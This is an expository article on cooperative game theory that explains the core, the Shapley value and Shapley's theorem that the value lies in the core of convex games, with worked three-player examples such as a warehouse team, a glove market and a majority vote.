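# When the Shapley value lies in the core: convex cooperative games and the effect of randomness

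## Coalitions, the core and the Shapley value

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can earn together and how they might share it. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and, for each group of them, the total that the group could earn by itself. It leaves out the moves that produce those totals. The approach goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, and much of the work since then focuses on two ideas about sharing. The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a single division that gives each player its average contribution.

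The Shapley value divides a team's gain by average contribution, but some subgroups may still do better by leaving. A pair of players can receive less than the two would earn on their own, and in some games no division would keep every group from leaving. Shapley proved in 1971 that neither problem arises in a convex game, one in which a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one inside it. Two games with three players each show what can go wrong without convexity.

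### Worth and superadditivity

Let N be a finite set of n players. A coalition is any subset of N, and N itself is the grand coalition. A game with transferable payoff assigns to every coalition S a real number v(S), the worth of S, with v(∅) = 0. "Transferable" means that the players have money, or something like it, which they can pass to one another one for one. A single number can therefore describe what a coalition can do, because its members can split the total however they like.

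Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines v(S) as what the coalition S can win for certain, whatever the other players do. He warns that this definition would set v(S) too low if outsiders could hurt S only by badly hurting themselves, since their threat should not be taken at face value. The usual model also leaves out externalities, as Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games*, so the worth of S does not depend on how the other players have grouped. This is a real restriction, because the joint profit of two merged firms normally depends on whether their rivals have merged too.

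*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a three-player warehouse team that can illustrate all the definitions. Players 1 and 2 are each worth 10 alone, and player 3 is worth 4. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 26, either of them with player 3 is worth 16, and all three are worth 36.

A game is superadditive if v(S∪T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no member in common, so that two separate groups lose nothing by merging. The warehouse game is superadditive because 26 is more than 10 + 10, 16 is more than 10 + 4, and 36 is more than 26 + 4 or 16 + 10. A game is not superadditive if two workers produce 3 each in separate aisles but only 5 in total when they work together and get in each other's way. Dividing v(N) makes little sense in that game, because the workers would produce more by staying separate.

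### The core

A division is a list of payments x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one for each player. Write x(S) for the sum of the payments to the members of S. The core is the set of all x such that

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

If x(S) < v(S) for some coalition S, then S blocks x, because its members could leave, earn v(S), and divide it so that each of them is better off. The economist Francis Edgeworth described the core in 1881 under the name "final settlements", and Donald Gillies introduced it to game theory in 1959.

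In the warehouse game an equal split of 12 each is not in the core, because players 1 and 2 would receive 24 between them and can earn 26 together. Since players 1 and 2 must get at least 26 of the 36, player 3 can have at most 10. By the same reasoning, players 1 and 2 can have at most 36 − 16 = 20 each. Each player must also get at least what they can earn alone, so the core consists of every division of 36 with 10 ≤ x₁ ≤ 20, 10 ≤ x₂ ≤ 20 and 4 ≤ x₃ ≤ 10. Drawn in the plane, these divisions form a hexagon. The players can still disagree about which of them to choose, and the core gives no basis for deciding.

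### The Shapley value

If the players join one at a time in some order and each receives the value it adds on joining, the resulting division is the marginal vector of that order. For the warehouse team, the order 1, 2, 3 gives 10 to player 1, 26 − 10 = 16 to player 2, and 36 − 26 = 10 to player 3. The Shapley value is the average of the marginal vectors over all n! orders.

| Joining order | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
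|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Average | 14⅔ | 14⅔ | 6⅔ |

The same player can add very different amounts depending on who is already there: player 1 brings 10 to an empty warehouse and 20 to one where both others are at work. Since many orders give a player the same predecessors, one can collect them into a formula:

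φᵢ(v) = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] · [v(S) − v(S∖{i})], summing over all coalitions S that contain i.

The second bracket is what player i adds to the rest of S. The first bracket is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the other members of S come before i. There are (|S| − 1)! ways to arrange them and (n − |S|)! ways to arrange the players who come after i.

The average lies in the core here because players 1 and 2 together receive 29⅓, more than the 26 they could earn on their own, and either of them together with player 3 receives 21⅓, more than the 16 that pair could earn.

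Shapley started from properties that a fair rule ought to have, rather than from joining orders, and asked which rules have them. Serrano lists four. Efficiency requires the payments to add up to v(N). Symmetry requires equal pay for two players who contribute the same to every coalition. A dummy player, one who adds nothing to any coalition, must get nothing. Additivity requires that if the players face two games at once, the payments in the combined game equal the sum of the payments in the two. Shapley's own 1953 version, which Sobolev reproduces in *Shapley value*, has three axioms because one condition covers both efficiency and the dummy rule. A coalition T is a carrier if v(S) = v(S∩T) for every S, meaning that players outside T never affect a coalition's worth. The condition is that the members of any carrier T share exactly v(T). N is always a carrier, which gives efficiency. If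 player i is a dummy, then N without i is also a carrier, and since both sets share the same total, i gets zero.

Exactly one rule satisfies these axioms. For a coalition T, consider the game in which a coalition earns a prize of 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are dummies, the members of T are interchangeable, and the total is 1, so each member of T must get 1/|T|. If the prize is c instead of 1, each member gets c/|T|. Every game is a sum of such games, with suitable prizes, in exactly one way, so by additivity each player's payment is the sum of their payments in those games. In the warehouse game the prizes are 10, 10 and 4 for the single players, 6 for the pair {1, 2}, 2 for each of the other pairs, and 2 for all three together. Player 1 therefore gets 10 + 3 + 1 + ⅔ = 14⅔, as in the table.

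Additivity is the obvious axiom to question. Serrano calls it a mathematical convenience with less moral content than the others. But Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the Shapley value still follows if additivity and the dummy rule are replaced with a single requirement, that a player's payoff depend only on its own marginal contributions.

Efficiency constrains what the grand coalition receives and the dummy rule constrains what a useless player receives, but none of these axioms guarantees that a pair of players receives at least what the two could earn on their own. The definition therefore doesn't ensure that the Shapley value is in the core, and sometimes it isn't.

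### The glove market

Players 1 and 2 each own a left glove, and player 3 owns a right one. A matched pair sells for 1 and a single glove sells for nothing, so v({1, 3}) = v({2, 3}) = v(N) = 1, and every other coalition is worth 0. Shapley (1958) studied markets of this kind, where a coalition's worth is proportional to the size of its smaller side, in *The Solutions of a Symmetric Market Game*. The game is superadditive, since combining two coalitions' gloves never breaks up a pair.

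In any core division, the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} must each receive at least 1, so x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1. Adding these gives x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ ≥ 2, and since x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, x₃ ≥ 1. Players 1 and 2 cannot receive less than zero, so the only core division is (0, 0, 1), which gives everything to player 3, the owner of the scarce glove. If player 1 received even 0.05, players 2 and 3 would have 0.95 between them and could do better by selling a pair without player 1.

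The Shapley value averages what each player adds over the six orders in which the players can arrive. Player 3 adds 1 in the four orders where player 3 comes second or third, because at least one left glove is already present. Player 1 completes the pair in the order 3, 1, 2, and player 2 completes it in the order 3, 2, 1. The average is (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Players 1 and 3 together receive 5/6 but could earn 1 by themselves, so they block this allocation, as do players 2 and 3.

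The gap between the Shapley value and the core persists beyond the smallest markets. Shapley computed the value for markets with up to eight traders on each side. When one trader faces two, the trader on the scarce side gets 0.667. At the same ratio, each trader on the scarce side gets 0.733 when two face four, and 0.802 when four face eight. The core gives each of them 1 in all three cases. The gap shrinks slowly as the market grows, and Shapley notes that it vanishes in the limit. It is much wider in nearly balanced markets. With seven traders against eight, the Shapley value gives each of the eight 0.341, while the core gives them nothing.

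Shapley offers a reason to see that difference as a fault in the core. If the long side has one trader too many, two of its members could withdraw from the market, with or without compensation, and make their own side the short one. The core ignores this tactic because it takes each coalition's worth as given and considers only which coalitions could profit by leaving. The Shapley value gives the long side some credit for such possibilities.

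Another of Shapley's models shows how much has to change before the Shapley value lies in the core. A landlord owns a field, and two peasants supply the labour. One peasant produces a crop worth 1, and two produce a crop worth c. The landlord earns 0 when joining first, 1 when joining second and c when joining third, so the landlord's Shapley value is (1 + c)/3, and the peasants split the rest equally. When c = 1, the second peasant adds nothing, and the game is the glove market with the landlord as player 3. In general, the landlord and one peasant together receive (1 + 4c)/6. They can earn 1 without the other peasant, so they have no incentive to leave as long as c is at least 1.25. The Shapley value is therefore in the core if the second peasant adds at least a quarter of what the first did. Convexity requires the second to add at least as much as the first, so c ≥ 2.

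### The majority game

The glove market has a nonempty core, but its Shapley value lies outside it. The core of the next game is empty. Three players vote on how to share 1, and any two of them can win the vote, so v(S) = 1 when S has two or three members and 0 otherwise. This game is also superadditive, because two disjoint coalitions out of three players cannot both have two members. By symmetry, the Shapley value is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Any pair then receives 2/3 but could get 1 on its own.

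No other division satisfies all three pairs either. A division in the core would need x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1. Each player appears in two of these conditions, so adding them gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3. The payments would then have to total at least 3/2, but there is only 1 to share, so the core is empty.

The game appears in parliaments in various forms. Serrano considers a chamber of 100 seats where 51 votes pass a law, with two parties of 46 seats, one of 5, and three of a single seat each. The one-seat parties are dummies, and any two of the other three have a majority, so the party with 5 seats has the same Shapley value, 1/3, as a party with 46. In another of his chambers, one party has 35 seats and five parties have 13 each. If the large party gets the whole prize, the five small ones can unite and take 0.2 each. The large party can then offer 1/3 to each of two small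 parties and keep 1/3 for itself, which all three prefer, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely.

Superadditivity does not rule this out, because it applies only to coalitions that do not overlap. In both three-player games the problem arises from pairs that share a member. Each pair's value includes that member's full contribution, although the member can join only one pair at a time.

### Balancing weights and the Bondareva–Shapley theorem

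The right condition allows for overlap by letting the players divide their time. Give each coalition S a weight λ(S) between 0 and 1 so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. These are balancing weights. Serrano reads them as a timetable: λ(S) is the fraction of its time that every member of S devotes to S, and each player's day is exactly full. A game is balanced if no timetable beats the grand coalition, that is, if

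Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N) for every system of balancing weights.

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that a game with transferable payoff has a nonempty core if and only if it is balanced. Olga Bondareva published it in Russian in 1963. Shapley found it independently and published it in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967).

For one direction, suppose x is in the core. Then v(S) ≤ x(S) for every S, so Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ Σ λ(S) x(S). Each player's payment has a total weight of 1 in the right-hand sum, so that sum equals x(N) = v(N). The other direction uses linear programming, the theory of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The core is nonempty exactly when the smallest total budget that satisfies the demands of all coalitions smaller than N is no more than v(N). By the duality theorem of linear programming, this budget equals the largest value of Σ λ(S) v(S) over all balancing weights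 on those coalitions, which is the quantity in the definition.

In the majority game, give each of the three pairs the weight 1/2. Every player belongs to two pairs, so the weights are balancing, and the weighted sum of the pairs' values is 3/2, which exceeds the total of 1 available. The excess is larger in the chamber with one party of 35 seats and five of 13. Its minimal winning coalitions are the ten that contain the large party and two small ones, and the five that contain four small parties. Weights of 0.1 on each of the ten and 0.15 on each of the five are balancing, and the weighted sum is 1.75.

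Checking every possible system of weights would be hopeless, since there are infinitely many. But it is enough to check the minimal balanced collections, those from which one cannot remove a coalition and still find balancing weights, as Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, note. With three players, the only such collection that is not simply a partition of the players is the set of three pairs. Superadditivity already takes care of the partitions. A superadditive game with three players therefore has a nonempty core exactly when

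v({1, 2}) + v({1, 3}) + v({2, 3}) ≤ 2 v(N).

The warehouse game easily satisfies this condition, since 58 is less than 72. The majority game fails it, since 3 is greater than 2. The glove market satisfies it with equality, since both sides are 2, and its core is a single point.

Balancedness settles whether the core has anything in it. It does not settle whether the Shapley value is there, as the glove market shows.

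### Two different questions

The core and the Shapley value can be read as answers to different questions, so their disagreement in the glove market need not be a contradiction. Serrano presents the core mainly as a prediction of what can survive when any group is free to leave, and the Shapley value mainly as a recommendation about who deserves what, though he admits that this simplifies matters. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the value more modestly as an evaluation, made in advance, of a player's prospects in the game. On that reading, a left-glove owner can have a value of 1/6 without being guaranteed that amount in a settlement.

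Two bargaining models illustrate the difference between the core and the Shapley value. In Motty Perry and Philip Reny's 1994 procedure, any player may propose a deal to any coalition at any moment, and a coalition that accepts takes its payoff and leaves. When the game and all its subgames have nonempty cores, and players use strategies that ignore past history, the stable outcomes are the core divisions. In Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's 1996 procedure, a player drawn at random makes an offer to everyone still in the game, and everyone must accept it. If anyone refuses, the proposer may have to drop out with nothing, and bargaining continues among those who remain. The expected outcome is the Shapley value.

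The glove market illustrates this in the simplest case, where a rejected proposer always drops out. If player 3 proposes, a refusal would leave two left gloves worth nothing, so player 3 can keep the whole 1. If player 1 proposes, a refusal would leave players 2 and 3 to split a pair evenly, so player 1 must offer them 1/2 each and keeps nothing. The same goes for player 2. Averaged over the three possible proposers, player 3 gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 2/3 and each of the others gets 1/6. Player 2 earns something here because players 1 and 3 cannot make a private deal that excludes it, and it would get nothing if they did.

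Which concept to use depends, then, on whether private deals are possible and how much one minds sudden jumps. The Shapley value always exists and changes smoothly with the worths, whereas a small change in the worths can empty the core. In the majority game with the grand coalition's worth raised to 1.5, the core contains only the division (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), and at 1.49 it is empty. Garrido-Merchán applies this to teams of learning agents, where a credit scheme decides how much of the team's reward each agent receives. If one party owns all the agents, the credits serve only as a training signal, and the smoothness of the Shapley value is what matters. If the agents have separate owners, a pair that gets 5/6 for work worth 1 has a reason to leave.

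## Convex games and Shapley's theorem of 1971

The warehouse game is convex, so its Shapley value lies in the core, and the team can pay by average contribution without giving any group a reason to leave. Shapley proved that the core of a convex game is never empty and always contains the Shapley value, first in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965), and then in the journal article *Cores of convex games* (1971). The proof takes only a few lines once convexity is defined in the right form.

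### Two definitions that agree

A game is convex if

v(S∪T) + v(S∩T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T.

Outside game theory, mathematicians call a function with this property supermodular. If S and T have no member in common, then S∩T is empty and has worth 0, so the inequality reduces to superadditivity. Convexity therefore adds conditions only on coalitions that overlap. The majority game is superadditive but not convex. The pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} are worth 1 each, but their union is worth 1 and their intersection, {2}, is worth 0, so the inequality fails.

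The other definition compares what one player adds to a small coalition with what the same player adds to a larger one. A game is convex if, whenever S is contained in T and player i belongs to neither,

v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T∪{i}) − v(T).

The incentive to join a coalition therefore never shrinks as the coalition grows.

*Cores of Convex Games* (Oyama, 2023), a set of lecture slides that follows Shapley's article, derives each definition from the other. Suppose the inequality on unions and intersections holds, and take S inside T with i outside T. The union of S∪{i} and T is T∪{i}, and their intersection is S, so the inequality gives v(T∪{i}) + v(S) ≥ v(S∪{i}) + v(T), which rearranges into the inequality on contributions.

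For the other direction, suppose a player's contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows, and take any S and T. Let the players who are in S but not in T join S∩T one by one, and let them join T in the same order. At every step, the group that began as T contains the group that began as S∩T, so the newcomer adds at least as much to the first group as to the second. Once all of them have joined, S∩T has become S and T has become S∪T. Adding up the steps gives v(S∪T) − v(T) ≥ v(S) − v(S∩T), as required.

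The name comes from an analogy with convex functions. If a coalition's worth depends only on its size, so that v(S) = f(|S|), the game is convex exactly when each new member raises f by at least as much as the previous one. For example, if any k players together earn k², the game is convex because successive members add 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

### How many inequalities a test needs

Ten players form 1,024 coalitions, counting the empty one, and so more than 500,000 pairs of coalitions. Testing convexity does not require going through them all. If a player's contribution never falls when one other person joins, then it never falls when several join in turn. It is therefore enough to check that

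v(C∪{i, j}) + v(C) ≥ v(C∪{i}) + v(C∪{j})

for every pair of players i and j and every coalition C that contains neither. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ⁻² choices of C for each pair, which makes n(n−1)2ⁿ⁻³ inequalities, the count that appears in Studený's *Basic facts concerning extreme supermodular functions* (2016). That is 6 for three players, 24 for four, 11,520 for ten and almost 50 million for twenty.

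The warehouse game passes all six:

| Pair | Already present | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | nobody | 26 + 0 ≥ 10 + 10 |
| 1 and 3 | nobody | 16 + 0 ≥ 10 + 4 |
| 2 and 3 | nobody | 16 + 0 ≥ 10 + 4 |
| 1 and 2 | player 3 | 36 + 4 ≥ 16 + 16 |
| 1 and 3 | player 2 | 36 + 10 ≥ 26 + 16 |
| 2 and 3 | player 1 | 36 + 10 ≥ 26 + 16 |

None of these inequalities can be left out. For example, if players 1 and 2 earned only 19 together, the inequality in the top row would fail, since 19 is less than 20, but the other five would still hold. *The cone of supermodular games on finite distributive lattices* (2018) credits the general result to Kuipers and colleagues and constructs, for each inequality, a game that violates only that one.

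According to *Supermodular Rank* (2023), convex games take up at most a fraction 0.85 to the power 2ⁿ of the volume of all possible games with n players. The bound is about 7 percent for four players and less than one part in 10⁷² for ten. Convexity therefore has to come from the structure of the situation, and a long table of estimated worths without such structure will almost certainly not be convex. These figures do not mean that convexity is rare in practice, because real games are not random draws.

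### Why the Shapley value is in the core

Number the players in the order in which they join, 1 to n, and take the marginal vector of that order. Its payments add up to v(N). Now take any coalition S and list its members as they arrive: i₁, i₂, …, iₛ. When iₖ arrives, the earlier members of S are already there, and some outsiders may be there too. The players that iₖ finds on arrival therefore include i₁, …, iₖ₋₁. By convexity, iₖ adds at least as much to this larger group as it would add to the earlier members of S alone:

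payment to iₖ ≥ v({i₁, …, iₖ}) − v({i₁, …, iₖ₋₁}).

Summing these inequalities over the members of S cancels every worth on the right except v(S) and v(∅) = 0, so S receives at least v(S). Since S was arbitrary, the marginal vector is in the core.

The order was also arbitrary, so every marginal vector is in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these vectors over all orders, so it also gives each coalition S at least v(S). Any other weighted average is in the core too. For example, a team could let senior members join late more often than junior ones and pay everyone the resulting weighted average.

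In the warehouse game, the order 2, 3, 1 illustrates the proof for the coalition S = {1, 3}. Player 3 joins after player 2 and adds 6, while it would earn 4 alone. Player 1 joins last and adds 20, while it would add 12 to player 3 alone. Together they receive 26, more than the 4 + 12 = 16 they could earn by themselves. Superadditivity is not enough for this argument, because it guarantees that a newcomer adds at least what it earns alone, but the proof also needs a newcomer to add at least what it would add to the members of S who have already joined. The glove market is superadditive but fails this second condition, since a left glove adds 1 to the right glove and 0 once another left glove has made the pair.

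The Shapley value of the warehouse game, (14⅔, 14⅔, 6⅔), gives every proper coalition more than it could earn on its own. The margin is smallest for player 3, at 2⅔.

The same argument shows that in a convex game a player's Shapley value never falls when the team expands. If a team S is part of a larger team T, then in any joining order of T, each member of S joins after at least the same players as it would if only S formed. It therefore adds at least as much in every order, and so also on average. In the warehouse, player 1 gets 10 working alone, 11 in a team with player 3, 13 in a team with player 2, and 14⅔ with both. A rule that sets payments for every team, always in that team's core and never falling for any player as the team grows, is a population monotonic allocation scheme. Every convex game has one, as *A Complete Characterization of Convexity in Flow Games* (2026) recalls. In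 terms of incentives, under the Shapley value of a convex game, no player prefers a smaller coalition to the grand coalition (Andreescu and Šunić, 2009).

### Unanimity games and their sums

The simplest convex games are the unanimity games, the single-prize games that served as building blocks in the derivation of the Shapley value. In the unanimity game on T, a member of T adds 1 if the rest of T is already present and 0 otherwise, and a player outside T always adds 0. A player's contribution therefore never falls as the coalition they join grows. The core consists of all the ways of splitting 1 among the members of T.

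Sums and positive multiples of convex games are convex, because adding inequalities or multiplying them by a positive number preserves them. Any sum of unanimity games with nonnegative prizes is therefore convex. These prizes are called Harsanyi dividends, and Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, call a game positive if none of its dividends is negative. The warehouse game is positive, which confirms that it is convex without using the table.

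For positive games, an even shorter proof shows that the Shapley value is in the core. Each prize goes only to the players who must be present to earn it, so the members of a coalition S keep every prize that S can earn by itself, and these prizes add up to v(S). They also receive nonnegative shares of the prizes they earn jointly with outsiders, so their total is at least v(S).

Czarnecki and colleagues apply convexity to indivisible goods, such as parliamentary seats or kidney transplants. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 jointly produce two items, and players 4 and 5 jointly produce one. The Shapley value gives 2/3 of an item to each of players 1, 2 and 3 and 1/2 to each of players 4 and 5. Rounding up the three largest shares would give all three items to players 1, 2 and 3, and players 4 and 5 would do better by leaving and making their own item. Czarnecki and colleagues instead award the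 items one at a time and recompute the remaining game after each award. Once players 1 and 2 have each received an item, the only item left is the one that players 4 and 5 produce, so one of them gets it. If every coalition's worth in a convex game is a whole number, the resulting division is always in the core.

If every coalition in a convex game has a whole-number value, the core contains a whole-number division, because the marginal vectors lie in the core and consist of whole numbers. Without convexity, the core may contain no such division. For example, if four players can split into separate pairs and each pair earns 1, the only division in the core gives each player 1/2.

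### Bankruptcy games

A bankrupt firm leaves an estate of 400, and three creditors have claims of 100, 200 and 300. What can a group of creditors count on? One cautious answer is whatever remains after everyone else has taken their full claim, or nothing if nothing remains:

v(S) = max(0, estate − claims of the creditors outside S).

Creditors 1 and 2 are each worth 0 alone, and creditor 3 is worth 100. The pair {1, 2} is worth 100, {1, 3} is worth 200, {2, 3} is worth 300, and all three are worth 400. *Cores of 3-distant convex games* (Bando, Hirai and colleagues, 2026) lists bankruptcy games as one economic setting where convex games arise. It also lists airport games, where players share the cost of a runway, and sequencing games, where they share the savings from reordering a queue.

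In a bankruptcy game, a coalition's balance is the estate minus the outsiders' claims, and its worth is that balance or zero, whichever is larger. When a creditor joins, the balance rises by that creditor's claim, and the worth rises by the part of that increase above zero. A larger coalition containing the first starts from a higher balance, so the creditor adds at least as much worth to it, which makes the game convex.

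The core here consists of all divisions of the estate that pay each creditor between zero and its full claim. Suppose the creditors arrive one at a time, and each takes its full claim or whatever is left, if that is less. If all six orders of arrival are equally likely, the average payments are 66⅔, 116⅔ and 216⅔. These averages are the Shapley value, because the payments for each order of arrival form the marginal vector of the reverse joining order.

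This bankruptcy game is convex but not positive. Its prizes are 100 for creditor 3 alone, 100 for {1, 2}, 100 for {1, 3}, 200 for {2, 3} and −100 for all three together. For a pair i, j and a coalition C, the difference between the two sides of the test inequality equals the sum of the prizes of all coalitions that contain both i and j and lie inside C∪{i, j}. A game is convex exactly when none of these sums is negative, and the smallest sum here is 100 − 100 = 0. In *A Minimal Test for Convex Games and the Shapley Value*, Voorneveld and Grahn (2001) proved that a set of conditions for convexity stated in terms of these prizes contains no redundant condition.

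### Weber's theorem and the shape of the core

The Weber set of a game is the convex hull of its marginal vectors, that is, the set of all their weighted averages. Robert Weber proved in 1988 that the core lies inside this set in every game, convex or not. Proofs normally used induction on the number of players until 1992, when Derks gave a short proof based on a standard result in convex analysis.

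Suppose x is in the core but outside the Weber set. Then a plane separates the two, which means that there are numbers y₁, …, yₙ such that Σ yᵢxᵢ < Σ yᵢmᵢ for every marginal vector m. Number the players so that y₁ ≥ y₂ ≥ … ≥ yₙ, let Tₖ be the set of the first k players, and let m be the marginal vector of the order 1, …, n. Under m each Tₖ receives exactly v(Tₖ), so regrouping the sum gives

Σ yᵢmᵢ = yₙ v(N) + Σₖ₍<ₙ₎ (yₖ − yₖ₊₁) v(Tₖ).

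The sum Σ yᵢxᵢ regroups the same way, with x(Tₖ) in place of v(Tₖ). Since x is in the core, x(N) = v(N) and x(Tₖ) ≥ v(Tₖ). The differences yₖ − yₖ₊₁ are nonnegative, so Σ yᵢxᵢ ≥ Σ yᵢmᵢ, which contradicts the separation.

The Weber set can be much larger than the core. In the glove market, the Weber set is the whole triangle of ways to split 1 among the three players, and the core is one corner of it. In a convex game every marginal vector is in the core, so every weighted average of them is too, and the two sets coincide.

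The core of a convex game is therefore a solid whose corners are the marginal vectors. In the warehouse game it is a hexagon, with one corner for each joining order. Shapley describes the value as the centre of gravity of these corners. This point differs slightly from the centre of the hexagon's area, which is about (14.59, 14.59, 6.83). In some convex games several orders lead to the same corner, and the average counts that corner once for each order.

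In a convex game, every coalition S receives exactly its worth v(S) in some core division. If the members of S join first, the resulting marginal vector gives them v(S) in total, and this vector lies in the core. In a game that is not convex, a coalition's worth may be so low that every core division gives the coalition more.

Shapley's article also shows that the core of a convex game is its only stable set, an older solution due to von Neumann and Morgenstern. One division dominates another if some coalition can obtain its members' shares of the first on its own and all its members prefer the first. A set of divisions is stable if no member dominates another member and every division outside the set is dominated by one inside. In general, a game may have many stable sets or none.

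### The converse

Ichiishi (1981), in *Super-modularity*, proved the converse of Shapley's theorem, that a game is convex if all its marginal vectors are in the core. The core therefore equals the Weber set exactly when the game is convex. *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2009) calls this result the Shapley–Ichiishi theorem.

To prove the converse, suppose the game is not convex. Then a test inequality fails for some pair i, j and some coalition C, so v(C∪{i, j}) − v(C∪{i}) < v(C∪{j}) − v(C). Let the members of C join first, then i, then j, then everyone else. The members of C together receive v(C), and j receives v(C∪{i, j}) − v(C∪{i}). By the failed inequality, C and j together receive less than v(C∪{j}), so they block the marginal vector. Bando, Hirai and colleagues (2026), in *Core nonemptiness for 2/3-convex games*, describe the failure as an incentive to jump the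 queue, since j would add more by joining just before i.

For example, in the warehouse game where players 1 and 2 earn only 19 together, the order 1, 2, 3 gives the players 10, 9 and 17, and player 2 would rather work alone for 10. In the order 2, 1, 3, player 1 gets 9 and would also rather work alone. The other four marginal vectors are unchanged and still in the core.

Checking only some of the n! marginal vectors is enough to test whether a game is convex. Each joining order tests n − 1 inequalities, one for each pair of neighbours in the order. With three players, the orders (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) cover all six inequalities, so a three-player game is convex if these three marginal vectors are in the core. In general, a test needs at least n·2ⁿ⁻³ orders, which for ten players is 1,280 out of 3,628,800. *Convexity and marginal vectors* (2002) constructs sets of marginal vectors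 that are enough to establish convexity, and proves that the share of all orders needed tends to zero as the number of players grows.

Ichiishi's condition requires every marginal vector to be in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these vectors, so it can be in the core even when some of them are not. For example, when players 1 and 2 earn 19 together, the Shapley value is (13½, 13½, 9), which is in the core, although two of the six marginal vectors are not.

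## Conditions weaker than convexity, 1981 to 2026

Convexity guarantees that the Shapley value is in the core, but it is not necessary. The warehouse team in which players 1 and 2 earn only 19 together is not convex, yet its Shapley value is in the core. For three-player games, we can state exactly how much stronger convexity is than necessary.

### Three players

From each coalition's worth, subtract what its members earn alone, then divide by the gain that remains for the grand coalition. Single players are now worth 0 and the grand coalition is worth 1. The core and the Shapley value shift and shrink in step, so one contains the other after the change exactly when it did before. Only the three pairs are left to describe. Label the players so that

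a = v({1, 2}) ≤ b = v({1, 3}) ≤ c = v({2, 3}).

If the game is superadditive, all three numbers lie between 0 and 1. The game is convex exactly when no two of them add up to more than 1, that is, when b + c ≤ 1. The core is nonempty exactly when a + b + c ≤ 2.

For the Shapley value, look at player 1, the one outside the strongest pair. Player 1 adds nothing when arriving first, a or b when arriving second, and 1 − c when arriving last. Averaging over the six orders gives

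φ₁ = (a + b)/6 + (1 − c)/3.

Players 2 and 3 share the rest, and they have no reason to leave if the rest is at least c, which means φ₁ ≤ 1 − c. Substituting the formula and multiplying by 6 gives

4c + a + b ≤ 4.

The corresponding conditions for the other two pairs are weaker, because they put the factor 4 on a smaller number. Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, conclude that the strongest pair alone decides the matter. Four games from the earlier sections land on four different levels:

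| Game | a, b, c | b + c (convex up to 1) | 4c + a + b (Shapley value in the core up to 4) | a + b + c (core nonempty up to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse team | 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 2/3 | 2⅓ | 5/6 |
| Landlord and two peasants, full crop worth 1.5 | 0, 2/3, 2/3 | 1⅓ | 3⅓ | 1⅓ |
| Glove market | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Majority game | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The distance between the levels can be large. In an example from Dehez and Pacini, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 25, 15 and 20 alone, and the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} earn 40, 69 and 66. The core is nonempty when the grand coalition is worth at least 91. The Shapley value is in the core from 97, and the game is convex only from 115.

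Dehez and Pacini also worked out how often each condition holds. They take every combination of a, b and c between 0 and 1 as equally likely and keep the games whose core is nonempty. The Shapley value is in the core in 64 percent of these games, while 30 percent are convex. The figures come from volumes. Inside the unit cube, the games with a nonempty core fill 5/6, those with the Shapley value in the core 8/15, and the convex ones 1/4. (Their closing remark that a fifth of the convex games are positive looks like a slip. Positive games fill 1/6 of the cube, which is a fifth of the games with a nonempty core and two thirds of the convex ones.)

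The 64 percent figure depends on that choice of measure, which treats the values of the three pairs as unrelated. If all pairs are worth the same, the Shapley value is the equal split, and it is in the core whenever the core is nonempty. For teams with similar members, the figure would therefore be close to 100 percent. The figures do not cover larger teams.

### Average convexity

For games with more players, the search for a weaker condition began with exactness. A game is exact if, for each coalition, some core division gives that coalition exactly its worth. Every convex game is exact. W. F. Lucas asked in 1978 whether the Shapley value of an exact game is always in the core. M. A. Rabie showed in 1981 that it is not, by giving an exact five-player game whose Shapley value lies outside the core.

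A condition that does work came from Inarra and Usategui (1993), in *The Shapley Value and Average Convex Games*. Write Δᵢ(S) = v(S) − v(S∖{i}) for what player i adds to the rest of S. Convexity requires Δᵢ(S) ≤ Δᵢ(T) for each player i in S whenever S lies inside T. Average convexity requires this only of the sum over the members of S:

Σ Δᵢ(S) ≤ Σ Δᵢ(T), both sums over the players i in S.

One member may therefore add less to the larger group, provided the other members of S make up for it. Slikker (1998), in *Average Convexity in Communication Situations*, gives a four-player example. Single players earn 0. The pairs {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} earn 6, and the other pairs earn 0. Any three players earn 9, and all four earn 16. The game is not convex, because player 2 adds 6 to player 3 but only 3 to players 3 and 4 together. Player 3 makes up the difference, adding 6 to player 2 and 9 to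 players 2 and 4. The contributions of players 2 and 3 total 12 in both {2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, so the condition holds with equality for these two groups. The Shapley value is (3½, 3½, 4½, 4½), which is in the core.

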